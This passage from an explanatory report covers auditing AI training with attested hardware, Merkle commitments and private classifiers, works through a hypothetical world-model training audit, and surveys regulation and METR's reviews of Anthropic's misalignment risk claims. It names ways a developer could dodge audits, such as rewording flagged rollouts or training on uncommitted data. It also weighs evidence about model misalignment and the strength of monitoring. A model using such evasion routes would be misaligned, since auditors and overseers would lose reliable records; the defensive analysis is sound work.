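3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurement and any data the program adds, such as the hash of a file it has produced.
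4. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the measurement matches an approved program.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Once the check succeeds, the customer sends the keys that decrypt its data. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company builds a private signing key into each of its latest GPUs at the factory, and no software can read it.

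### Following a dataset through Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, used this hardware to sign each step in the making of a model. They wanted to protect companies that rent computing power or download models from others, but an auditor could use the same records. Suppose a developer cleans a dataset and uses it to fine-tune BERT, a language model that the prototype also used. The signed statements would cover the following:

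| Step | Hashes of the inputs | Hash of the output | Also covered by the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Raw dataset | Cleaned dataset | Cleaning program, state of the hardware |
| Training | Cleaned dataset, original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | Training program and settings, state of the hardware, hash of the cleaning statement |
| Evaluation | Fine-tuned BERT, test set | Scores | Evaluation program, state of the hardware, hash of the training statement |

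Each statement includes the hashes of the statements for its inputs, so an auditor can trace the final model back to the raw dataset. A public log stores the statements in a Merkle tree, along with the approved hashes of datasets, models and software.

Before training starts, Atlas checks who signed the cleaning statement and whether the dataset matches its approved hash. It then checks the hardware report and follows the chain back as far as the auditor's rules require. These checks would expose a row the developer changed after cleaning, but not one changed before cleaning, because the first hash records only what the cleaning program received.

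Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, propose that publishers sign their models with ordinary digital signatures and record the signatures in a public log. These signatures show that a download is the model its publisher released, but not how the publisher made it. Publishers have used the signing feature on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, for fewer than 2% of the models there.

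In preliminary tests, Atlas made training less than 8% slower, mainly because writing the records took time. Checking time grew in proportion to the size of the model, and storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half. The prototype relied on Intel processors for its protection. Spoczynski and colleagues describe support for attesting GPUs as limited and leave training across several machines to future work, so the 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much Atlas would slow down training for a large model.

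The design does not address reinforcement learning specifically, but a developer could apply it by signing two statements for each batch. The first would link the policy's checkpoint, the environment and the random seeds to the Merkle root of the rollouts. The second would link that root and the old checkpoint to the new one. If the approved program saved only what the policy generated, the developer could not add a handwritten solution. The program could also discard unwanted rollouts by a fixed rule, which its measurement would cover. However, if the policy visited a live website, the first statement would not show whether the developer controlled the site.

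### Training on confidential GPUs

Large models train on GPUs that constantly exchange data, and someone could read or alter that data on any link between them. In August 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode supported Blackwell GPUs only one at a time. The older Hopper generation had an eight-GPU mode, but NVIDIA left the links between those GPUs unencrypted for speed. By mid-2026, up to eight Blackwell GPUs could work together with encrypted links. The newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, and an executive quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* said that it covers training data as well as finished models.

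Early estimates of the slowdown from encryption were high. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied training in which each GPU processes different data and the GPUs then combine their gradients. With n GPUs and k gradient exchanges per training step, they count 4 × k × (n − 1) encryption and checking operations. The language model GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per step, so four GPUs had to perform 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. This made training take 41.6 times as long, or about three times as long after they combined the exchanges into fewer, larger ones. They imitated the encryption with their own code because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary software.

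Measurements on real hardware are far better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two models on eight GPUs with the protection on and off:

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
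| About 43 billion weights, divided into specialised parts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs. They divided the models among the GPUs differently from Lee and colleagues, so better hardware may not explain all of the improvement.

The tests did not cover training across several machines, which is harder to protect. A GPU normally sends data straight to the network card, but the protected mode blocks this route, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. In the tests, the encrypted link between a processor and a GPU carried between 3.5 and 10 GB per second. The gradients of the 41-billion-weight model take up about 82 GB at two bytes per weight, or roughly 10 GB for each of eight GPUs. Each crossing of that link would take one to three seconds, and combining gradients across machines takes several crossings. That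 could add substantially to a 15.8-second step, although some transfers could overlap with other work. A new standard, TDISP, would remove the detour by letting the network card join the protected environment, but the tested hardware did not support it.

### Letting a classifier read private rollouts

Attested hardware could also let an auditor ask questions about rollouts without reading them. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google already does something similar to learn what people use its Recorder app for. Phones encrypt transcripts of recordings from users who have agreed to share them, and attach a list of the programs allowed to process them. A key service, itself running in a trusted execution environment, gives the decryption key only to those programs. One of them runs Gemma, a small language model, which sorts the transcripts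 into topics. Google sees only the number of transcripts in each topic, with random noise added.

An auditor could use the same arrangement to find out how many of a million rollouts show an agent deceiving a customer. The developer would encrypt the rollouts, and a classifier inside the protected environment would read them and release a count. The program must also compute the rollouts' Merkle root and include it in the signed report. Otherwise the developer could submit a million harmless rollouts that it never used for training.

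The noise prevents anyone from learning much about a single transcript, even with a question designed to single it out. At the privacy setting in Google's published example, including or removing one user's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance. For a simple count, one standard way to achieve this is to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A true count of 3,217 might come out as 3,216 or 3,219, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But the noise hides the difference between zero and one, so the developer couldn't use a noisy count to prove that no rollout contains a particular exam problem. The auditor would need an exact count for that, and the developer would want to approve the question first.

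The classifier's own mistakes matter more than the noise. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless rollouts, a million harmless rollouts would give a count of about 5,000. The auditor would have to measure the error rate on examples with known answers. A developer that knew the classifier in advance could also run it on the rollouts and reword any it flagged, so the auditor should keep the questions secret until the developer has committed to the rollouts.

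In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that tests a model without revealing the model to the auditor or the test to the developer. The developer loads an encrypted model, the auditor loads an encrypted test, and the hardware signs a single overall result. Because the system could not use a GPU, running a compressed 8-billion-weight model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. At those prices, processing a million rollouts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $58,000 instead of $1,200. Confidential GPUs should bring the cost close to the lower figure, since Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of only 1% to 3% when running models on well-configured systems.

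If the auditor's program is secret, the developer has to worry about what it might leak. A count between zero and a million can carry at most about 20 bits, but repeated questions would reveal more. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's key service limits how many times each upload can contribute to a result. An audit could set a similar limit for each batch of rollouts.

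### Whom the auditor has to trust

The manufacturer could sign a false report or help someone else do so. Google's system therefore assumes that the chip maker and the company operating the system are independent and do not conspire. That assumption would fail for a developer that trained on chips it designed. Lagzdin and Ramage hope to extend their system to TPUs, Google's own AI chips. An auditor of Google would then have to trust reports from Google's hardware.

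Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers and letting each party choose which signature to believe. However, each additional system is another place where the secret data could leak. Repeating a large training run this way would also multiply its cost.

The auditor must also know what the measured program does, because a hash identifies a program but does not show whether it reads an undisclosed file. Google publishes its source code and makes the build repeatable, so anyone can compile the program and compare hashes. A developer with secret training code could let the auditor inspect it in private. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) suggests that a public AI model could examine secret code during attestation, but describes the result as a soft guarantee. A measurement taken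 at startup does not cover code the program downloads later, so the approved program must block such code.

A greater difficulty is that the developer being audited may own the machines, keep them for years and employ skilled engineers. Cloud customers, by contrast, use this hardware for protection from a company that has little to gain by attacking it. Researchers have shown that physical attacks on such hardware are possible. Atlas excludes these attacks from its threat model, and Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge known weaknesses in current trusted execution environments. An auditor could rely on the hardware more if an independent company housed the machines and controlled access to them. The unencrypted links of the eight-GPU Hopper mode would be particularly unsuitable in a developer's own building.

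A flaw discovered after training also raises doubts about older signatures, since the developer may have known about it earlier. Promptly publishing each signed statement in an outside log at least prevents the developer from later using the flaw to forge backdated ones.

### Attestation compared with mathematical proof

Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in a manufacturer. Even a developer that controls every machine and cable cannot prove a false statement about its committed data without breaking the underlying mathematics. But for a large training run, proving more than a small sample of the computation is impractical, and the sample would probably miss a small change.

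Attestation can cover the whole computation using the GPU's ordinary arithmetic, and on a single machine it adds perhaps 10% to 25% to training time. Nobody has to repeat the run, so small rounding differences do not matter. If the hardware is sound, a developer that adds 500 exam problems to one training step must either declare them or get a signature on a different program. But an attacker who breaks the hardware can sign any statement, including a claim about a run that never happened.

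Whether attestation or a mathematical proof is better depends on what the auditor fears. Attestation is more useful against a developer that might hide a small amount of data but could not defeat the hardware. A proof is safer against a developer that could defeat the hardware, even if it establishes less. An auditor could combine the two methods by requiring signatures for every step and asking for proofs or re-runs of a few steps chosen at random. These checks could expose large-scale forgery even if the signatures looked valid.

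### Which of the five claims attestation supports

If the hardware is sound and the program has been carefully checked, attestation supports claims about the integrity, origin and use of rollouts. The signed hashes reveal later changes, the generation step shows which policy and environment produced the rollouts, and the training step shows that the rollouts went into the update. Attestation can also support claims about content, to the extent that the classifier is accurate. To support a claim of completeness, the statements must form an unbroken chain from the start of pretraining to the released model, and the approved programs must not read any undeclared data.

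Even a complete chain describes only one model. Suppose the developer trains model A on attested machines and, elsewhere, trains model B from the same starting weights with 500 exam problems added. The signatures for A remain valid. If the developer releases B under A's name, anyone who has the weights can detect the swap by comparing hashes. Customers of an online service don't have the weights, so the service would have to run on attested hardware too. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model that produced it.

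The developer might never release B. It could use B to write worked solutions, then add them to A's training data labeled as the work of human experts. A's signed record would contain every solution, but not the exam problems that B had learned from. To rule this out, the auditor would have to account for the developer's other computers, which have not signed any records.

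## A worked example of an agent trained in a generated world

Some recent agents learn by practising inside a world model. The developer of such an agent has to account for that model as well as the policy.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft. A world model first learned to predict the game from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The policy then practised by reinforcement learning entirely inside that model. In the real game, it later made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts, compared with 11% for an agent that only imitated the recordings. Each practice rollout begins with a clip of human play, so it is partly real. The policy works on the world model's compressed representations instead of images, and the researchers decode the representations into video only so that people can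 look at them. A log of this training would need to include both the representations and the decoder.

The SIMA Team (2025) trained an agent inside worlds made by Genie 3, Google DeepMind's world model, in *SIMA 2*. Genie 3 generates 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. The agent practised tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. The language model Gemini watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. After training on this scored experience, the agent also did better on most test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, came out on 27 October 2026, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*.

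### A hypothetical run of 10 million rollouts

The following training run is invented, but its speeds and error rates come from real systems. A developer trains a delivery robot's policy in generated streets. The run produces 10 million rollouts of 30 seconds each, about nine and a half years of experience, in 1,000 rounds of 10,000. A reward model scores every rollout from 0 to 100, and the developer trains on the 4 million that score at least 50.

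The world model resembles World-T3 (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which generates video in response to camera movements. World-T3 takes 22.59 seconds to make a 30-second clip on one GPU, so ten million clips would take about 63,000 GPU-hours.

The developer has to make its commitments in a fixed order:

| When | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Before the first round | The world model's weights, code and settings; the reward model and its scoring instructions; the starting images and prompts; the rule for choosing seeds; the rule for selecting rollouts |
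| Before each round | The current policy checkpoint; the prompt and seed for each numbered rollout; the type of GPU and the rollouts that will share a batch |
| After each round, before selection | The actions, frames, sound, reward and reason for stopping of every rollout, including failures |
| After selection, before the update | The list of selected rollouts |
| After the update | The new policy checkpoint |

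If the developer committed only after selecting, the 6 million rejected rollouts would leave no trace.

A single commitment to the world model may not be enough, because the model can change during training. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that uses the policy's rollouts to update the world model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only a changed policy reaches. A developer using it would have to commit to every version. World-T3 changes even during a rollout, because it stores scenes in a small set of extra weights so that a street looks the same when the camera returns. An auditor checking the middle of a rollout needs those weights as they were at that moment, or has to rebuild them from the earlier frames.

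The developer puts each round's rollouts into a Merkle tree with 14 levels, enough for 16,384 items, and joins the 1,000 roots in another tree with ten levels. The path from one rollout to the final root has 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes in total. A single tree over all 10 million rollouts would also need 24 hashes, since 10 million lies between 2²³ and 2²⁴. A smaller tree over the 465 frames in each rollout would let the developer reveal one frame without the others, and would add nine hashes to the path.

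Once the developer has committed to everything, the auditor picks 3,000 of the 10 million rollouts at random. If 10,000 of the rollouts (0.1%) are of a certain type, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. If only 100 are of that type, the chance is 3%.

These figures apply only to committed rollouts. If the developer also trained on 50,000 rollouts that it never put in the tree, the auditor would find none of them, even after drawing all 10 million committed rollouts.

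### "These rollouts came from this world model"

The developer's first statement to the auditor covers only origin, not use, completeness or content, and relies on the published roots for integrity. A world model is in one respect easier to check than a live website, because it is a program that the developer can commit to. The auditor can load the weights, supply the recorded prompt, seed and actions, and check whether the model produces the same video, although it often will not, even if the developer is honest.

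The cause is numerical drift. In *Action Forcing*, Sundar, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a world model from the video of small street robots and ran it with the same weights and seeds on different GPUs. The average pixel value of the frames differed by 0.43 in the first half-second. The difference grew to 13.08 in the eighth half-second because the model builds each stretch of video on the one before. The events in the scene changed too. When the researchers divided the picture into 64 cells and counted those with movement not caused by the camera, the count in one scene fell from 19 to 1.

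The developer has to keep what the policy saw, either the frames or a compressed form that restores them exactly. The uncompressed frames would fill about 12,600 TB. Storing only the prompts, seeds and actions would take far less space, but video regenerated from them for the auditor could differ from the original, for example by adding or leaving out a street fight.

A rollout's result can even depend on the other rollouts running on the same GPU. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six image generators. Exact repeats of a run matched bit for bit, but generating an image in a batch instead of alone usually changed it, even with the same prompt and seed. With one model, none of 100 batched images matched the version made alone. Most were different but equally good pictures. An auditor may therefore have to rerun all eight rollouts in a batch to reproduce one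 of them exactly.

Starting each check from recorded data limits the drift, as it does in proof-of-learning. World-T3 generates 12 frames at a time, so a 30-second rollout has 39 blocks. The auditor can supply the recorded earlier frames, generate only the next block and compare it with the recorded block. Checking every block of 3,000 rollouts this way would take about 19 GPU-hours at World-T3's normal speed, plus the time to rebuild the model's memory.

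The auditor must still decide how much difference to accept. Wu and colleagues compared five-second videos made with the same seed at different numerical precisions. The typical pixel error was about 11 on a scale of 0 to 255, while changing the seed gave about 32. A limit of 20 would separate these cases, but it would also let some edits pass. Changing 1% of the pixels by 100 levels in every frame, enough to paint out a knife, would raise an error of 11 only to about 15. Block-by-block checks should allow a stricter limit. Wu and colleagues did not measure what that limit could be, because they were testing a faster version of their software rather than looking for forgeries.

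Exact arithmetic would remove the need for a limit. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software whose linear layers give identical results on three generations of GPU. A video model also uses attention and convolutions, whose results would have to match across GPUs too. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses the related problem of how an auditor can repeat a GPU's computation on a CPU.

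As with the CartPole log, regenerating the environment does not show who chose the actions, so the actions need a separate check. *DiFR* (2025) compares each token a language model outputs with the one a trusted copy picks using the same seed. Within 300 tokens, it could detect almost perfectly that someone had compressed the model to 4-bit numbers. SIMA 2 outputs its actions as tokens, so a similar test might work for such an agent if the auditor gives the trusted copy the recorded frames.

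Attested hardware would avoid these comparisons by signing a record of the original computation. In a zero-knowledge proof, the world model would account for a large share of the work. World-T3 makes four passes through a 5-billion-weight network for each block, or 156 passes for one clip, not counting the computation for its memory and decoder.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* states that all of the model's video and audio will carry an invisible watermark. The watermark could help show that a rollout came from a Google model, but not which weights, prompt or seed produced it. It would be weak evidence in an audit of Google, because Google could presumably add the watermark to other videos.

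### "Only these were trained on"

If "these" means the 4 million selected rollouts, the developer is making claims about both use and completeness. Re-running the updates or providing a certificate that covers every training step could support both claims. The weak point is the rollouts outside the list, both those the developer discarded and any it never logged.

The auditor can easily repeat the selection. A score from 0 to 100 fits in one byte, so all 10 million scores take 10 MB, and a simple program can check that the developer kept every rollout that scored at least 50 and no others. The auditor also needs to check the scores by running the committed reward model again on a sample of rollouts. If the developer wrote the scoring instructions after seeing the rollouts, it could have designed them to favour the ones it wanted.

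Numbering the rollouts in advance prevents the developer from quietly leaving one out, because its number would be missing. But the developer could still generate rollout 5,000 in 20 different batches, get 20 different videos from the same prompt and seed because of drift, and log the one it likes best. Any of them would pass the origin check as long as the log listed the batch it came from. The developer therefore has to commit to the batches before the round starts.

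A developer could reopen the gap by claiming that a GPU had crashed and running the rollout again in a new batch. The rules could require the developer to log the frames produced before the crash and repeat the original batch on the same type of GPU. The auditor should also compare the scores of rerun rollouts with those of the other rollouts. If reruns succeeded much more often, the crashes were probably not random.

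"Trained on" also needs a definition. For Dreamer 4's initial training, Hafner and colleagues drew half the clips at random and half from successful play. They trained the policy to imitate only the successful half and the world model to predict only the random half, so that the world model would not predict success too often. In the later practice stage, as in GRPO, the policy also learned from failures, so a rollout in which the robot hits a pedestrian could teach it to avoid pedestrians. A list of rollouts shows this only if the developer also records which part of the model learned from each one and whether training made the behavior more or less likely.

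Finally, the statement can be true of one stage of training without being true of the whole agent. SIMA 2, for example, was a Gemini model that had learned from human gameplay before it entered Genie 3. An agent's own experience can also help train the next version (Google DeepMind, 2025), so each earlier version would need its own record, just as pretraining does.

### "None showed violence"

This statement is about the content of the rollouts in the tree. It applies to the model's training only if the claims of use and completeness also hold, because the developer could have trained on violent rollouts outside the tree.

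The developer and auditor first have to agree on what counts. Dreamer 4's world model generates fights with monsters, and SIMA 2 hunts deer in one of its games. People can disagree even about simpler questions, such as whether an agent completed its task. The SIMA Team collected five ratings for each video because human raters did not always agree on this.

Peaceful prompts do not prove that the rollouts were peaceful, because world models add things nobody asked for. Sundar and colleagues looked for objects that appeared from nowhere, such as a vehicle on an empty patch of ground. One model produced them in 19.9% of its rollouts, while the rate across five other outside models was 0.23%. A person or an automated system therefore has to examine the rollouts themselves.

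A classifier can examine all 10 million, but its errors are the weakest part of the check. The one that Sundar and colleagues used for sudden objects found 12 of 15 confirmed cases and raised no false alarms in 22 clean videos. A violence classifier with the same detection rate would miss about 2,000 of 10,000 violent rollouts. The misses would probably not be random. A classifier that had learned to rely on weapons as a sign of violence might miss every shove, and one that processed only the frames would miss a spoken threat.

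The 22 clean videos are also too few to show how often false alarms occur. A classifier with a 13% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 22. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 1.3 million of the 10 million rollouts.

Drift also affects classifiers. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that interpret video, found that internal values for single items differed by up to 0.113 between types of GPU, while the averages agreed to within 0.0059. The developer and auditor could therefore get nearly the same total and still disagree about a borderline rollout. That disagreement matters when the claim is that no rollouts of a given kind occurred.

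The auditor could have people watch a random sample of the rollouts that the classifier cleared. Watching 3,000 clips would take 25 hours, or 125 hours in total with five raters per clip. If the raters found no violence, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the cleared rollouts contained violence that the raters would recognise. Almost 10,000 violent rollouts could still remain. A single violent rollout would be as hard to find as a single altered segment of training, because people would have to watch nearly all the cleared rollouts and the developer would have to make them available.

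### The world model's own training data

Even a perfect record of the rollouts does not show where the generated world came from. Suppose the developer trained its world model on recordings from customers' doorbell cameras. The developer could truthfully say that the robot's policy was trained only in generated streets, even though the layout of those streets and the habits of the people in them came from the customers' recordings.

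The content of a generated world depends heavily on this earlier data. Hafner and colleagues found that a world model trained only on Minecraft's ordinary landscape did badly at continuing scenes from the game's underworld. Even a small amount of footage can matter. Sundar and colleagues had only about 55 minutes of sustained reverse driving in all the street-robot video available to them. They showed the model these clips six times as often as their share of the footage, and it learned to drive backwards on command.

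An auditor could therefore learn something about the training data by prompting the world model for particular scenes. A detailed underworld would suggest that the training data included one, but a poor result would prove little, because the auditor might have used the wrong prompt or the data might have affected the model in some other way.

Many developers could not document the data even if they wanted to. Wu and colleagues made World-T3 by training Wan, a pretrained video model, on 908,000 video clips. They could commit to the clips and to the Wan weights they received, but proving what Wan was trained on would require a training record from its makers.

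The dependence can extend to several models. In SIMA 2's training, Gemini supplied the rewards and, in some experiments, the tasks, and the agent was also a Gemini model. Genie 4 uses Gemini models to plan events and to make its worlds look and behave realistically. If an agent like SIMA 2 trained in Genie 4, undisclosed data used to train Gemini could influence the world, the tasks, the scores and the agent's first actions. A system like World-VLA-Loop adds a circular dependence, because each version of the world model learns from the policy's rollouts and then generates the next ones. Hashing every version in order would let an auditor trace them back to the first world model, but not beyond it.

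Whether this matters depends on what the developer is trying to show. The developer can show that 3,000 sampled rollouts contain no violence without knowing the world model's training data, because the evidence is in the frames, but it needs a record of how the world model was trained to show that the policy learned nothing from customers' recordings. Using a world model that someone else had published before the project began would offer partial reassurance, because an old timestamp on the model's hash would show that the developer had not built it to teach this policy something in particular, even if nobody knew what was in its data.

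### What timings, counts and sizes reveal

Salted hashes hide the content of the rollouts, but the length of a Merkle path still reveals roughly how many there were. A tree with 24 levels has room for 16.8 million rollouts, and a developer would have little reason to build one that large for 10,000.

The number of selected rollouts is more sensitive. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 rollouts pass in the first round, 4,200 halfway through and 6,300 at the end. Anyone who sees these counts can see how quickly the policy learns, and a competitor could tell when progress stalled.

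The time between published roots can help identify the world model. With 1,000 GPUs, each would generate ten clips per round. World-T3 would take a little under four minutes to do this, not counting the policy's own computation. LingBot-Fast, another model that Wu and colleagues timed, takes 292.54 seconds per clip, so a round would take about 49 minutes. Someone who knew the number of GPUs could easily tell the two models apart.

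Timing can also reveal what happened in a single rollout. Once World-T3's short-term memory is full, every block takes about 0.59 seconds to generate, however long the video already is. If each rollout ended when the robot reached its destination, anyone who could see how long the GPU was busy could work out how long the trip took. A rollout that ran for the full 30 seconds would probably have failed.

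File sizes reveal similar things, even if the developer encrypts the files. Sundar and colleagues encoded their own model's videos at about 7.5 megabits per second and those of other models at about 1.6, so a 30-second file would be about 28 MB for their model and 6 MB for the others. Videos with more independent movement also tended to have higher bitrates, although the association was weak.

The developer can hide much of this by making every rollout the same length and padding every file to the same size, which takes extra computing time and storage. Hiding the number of rollouts interferes more with an audit. If the developer added 10 million blank entries to the tree, about half of the auditor's 3,000 draws would be blanks. The chance of drawing at least one rollout of a type that makes up 0.1% of the real rollouts would fall from 95% to 78%, and the auditor would need twice as many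 draws to get back to 95%. Each blank must also be a real commitment that the developer can open. Otherwise the developer could refuse to show a violent rollout by claiming that the entry was blank.

Publishing at fixed times would hide how long each round takes, but it would weaken the protection from frequent timestamps. With one root an hour, the developer could run about 16 rounds, see how the policy had turned out, and then rewrite the rollouts from the first round before publishing the root.

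## What auditors and regulators can ask for today

A developer could make the commitments in the delivery-robot example on its next training run, but current law gives it little reason to. The European Union requires a written summary of training data, and three American states have passed laws requiring safety plans and incident reports. None of these rules appears to require a hash or any other cryptographic commitment to the training data.

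| Rule | What the developer must produce | Outside check | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public summary of training data; fuller technical documentation on request | The EU's AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | No mandatory audit | January 2026 |
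| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No mandatory audit | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Annual independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal safety standards and a plan for technical controls | An external auditor that the company hires | Voluntary; first deadlines in December 2026 |

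### The EU's summary of training data

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to publish a summary of its training content by the time the model goes on the EU market. The summary covers every stage of training, including reinforcement learning, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain. A developer that breaks the rule can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

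The form has only a few lines on generated experience. The developer states whether it trained on data from other AI models, including feedback from an AI model during reinforcement learning. The developer names those models if they are on the market and describes any others, including its own unreleased ones. Human feedback goes under "other sources". The eight maths rollouts don't fit neatly under either heading, because the policy wrote them and a program scored them.

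A developer that trained a policy inside a world model would probably have to disclose that world model. It would also have to describe the world model's training data in general terms, if it knows what the data was and people need the information to exercise their legal rights. Customers whose doorbell recordings ended up in the data might need it for that purpose. But the developer would not have to describe any individual rollout.

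Developers report the amount of data on the form only in very broad ranges. Suppose the Act applied to the delivery robot's policy. Its 10 million rollouts of 30 seconds come to about 83,000 hours of video, and the 4 million that the developer trained on come to about 33,000. Both fall in the range "10,000 to 1 million hours", so the developer would tick the same box whether or not it had used the other 6 million. It might not have to count the rollouts, since the Commission allows developers to leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, and rollouts generated during training would plausibly qualify.

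The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used specific content. The Commission also limits the detail in the summary to protect trade secrets, including how developers select their data. These choices suit a document meant to help copyright holders and other members of the public find out whether they have a claim, but they make the summary weak evidence for an auditor, who would be comparing one statement by the developer with another.

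The Act separately requires technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the training methods, where the data came from, how the developer selected it and how much computing the training used. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but the developer writes it and does not have to commit to any of its contents before training ends.

### State laws and the White House accord

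The three state laws follow a common template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. They mainly cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the laws' deadlines for reporting incidents.

Training matters to these laws mostly because it determines which models they cover. The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used for reinforcement learning. A developer whose model is just over the limit could escape the law by underreporting the operations it used for reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that regulators enforcing such thresholds have to rely on what developers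 report.

The annual audit in Illinois is the most useful of these requirements for checking training. According to DLA Piper (2026), no other American AI law requires a third-party audit, although a discussion draft in Congress shows that other lawmakers are considering one. Cooley (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting safety procedures to demonstrating that they work.

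Under the engrossed bill, the auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see that version.

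The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own safety framework. The bill's audit provisions don't require the auditor to examine rollouts or compare training records with the released weights. A developer could widen the audit by promising in its framework to publish a Merkle root after every round of training. The law would then require it to keep the promise, and the auditor would have to check that it did. A materially misleading statement about the promise would also be illegal, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

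The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026, is looser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the published commitments mentions training records, but a company could include them in its internal standards.

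The choice of auditor is also contentious. Desai (2026), discussing who audits the auditors in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's safety claims. They are good examples of current outside review.

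Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in part that the company's models are unlikely to be misaligned, that is, to pursue goals the company did not intend. The argument relies partly on the claims that the training processes it used were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment. Both claims depend on what happened during training, so a reliable training record would help a reviewer test them.

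Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They judged the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

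Private access therefore changed what the reviewers believed. But they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. If the report had left out a training environment or misdescribed its rewards, they would have had no log to check it against. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

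Anthropic has since offered much more. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasons that some information, including details of training, is too commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish, so evaluators should see it privately and publish their conclusions.

The first results appeared in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that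 those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public learned of a significant disagreement without seeing most of the evidence behind it. Readers have to trust METR, which had to trust that Anthropic's records were complete and unaltered.

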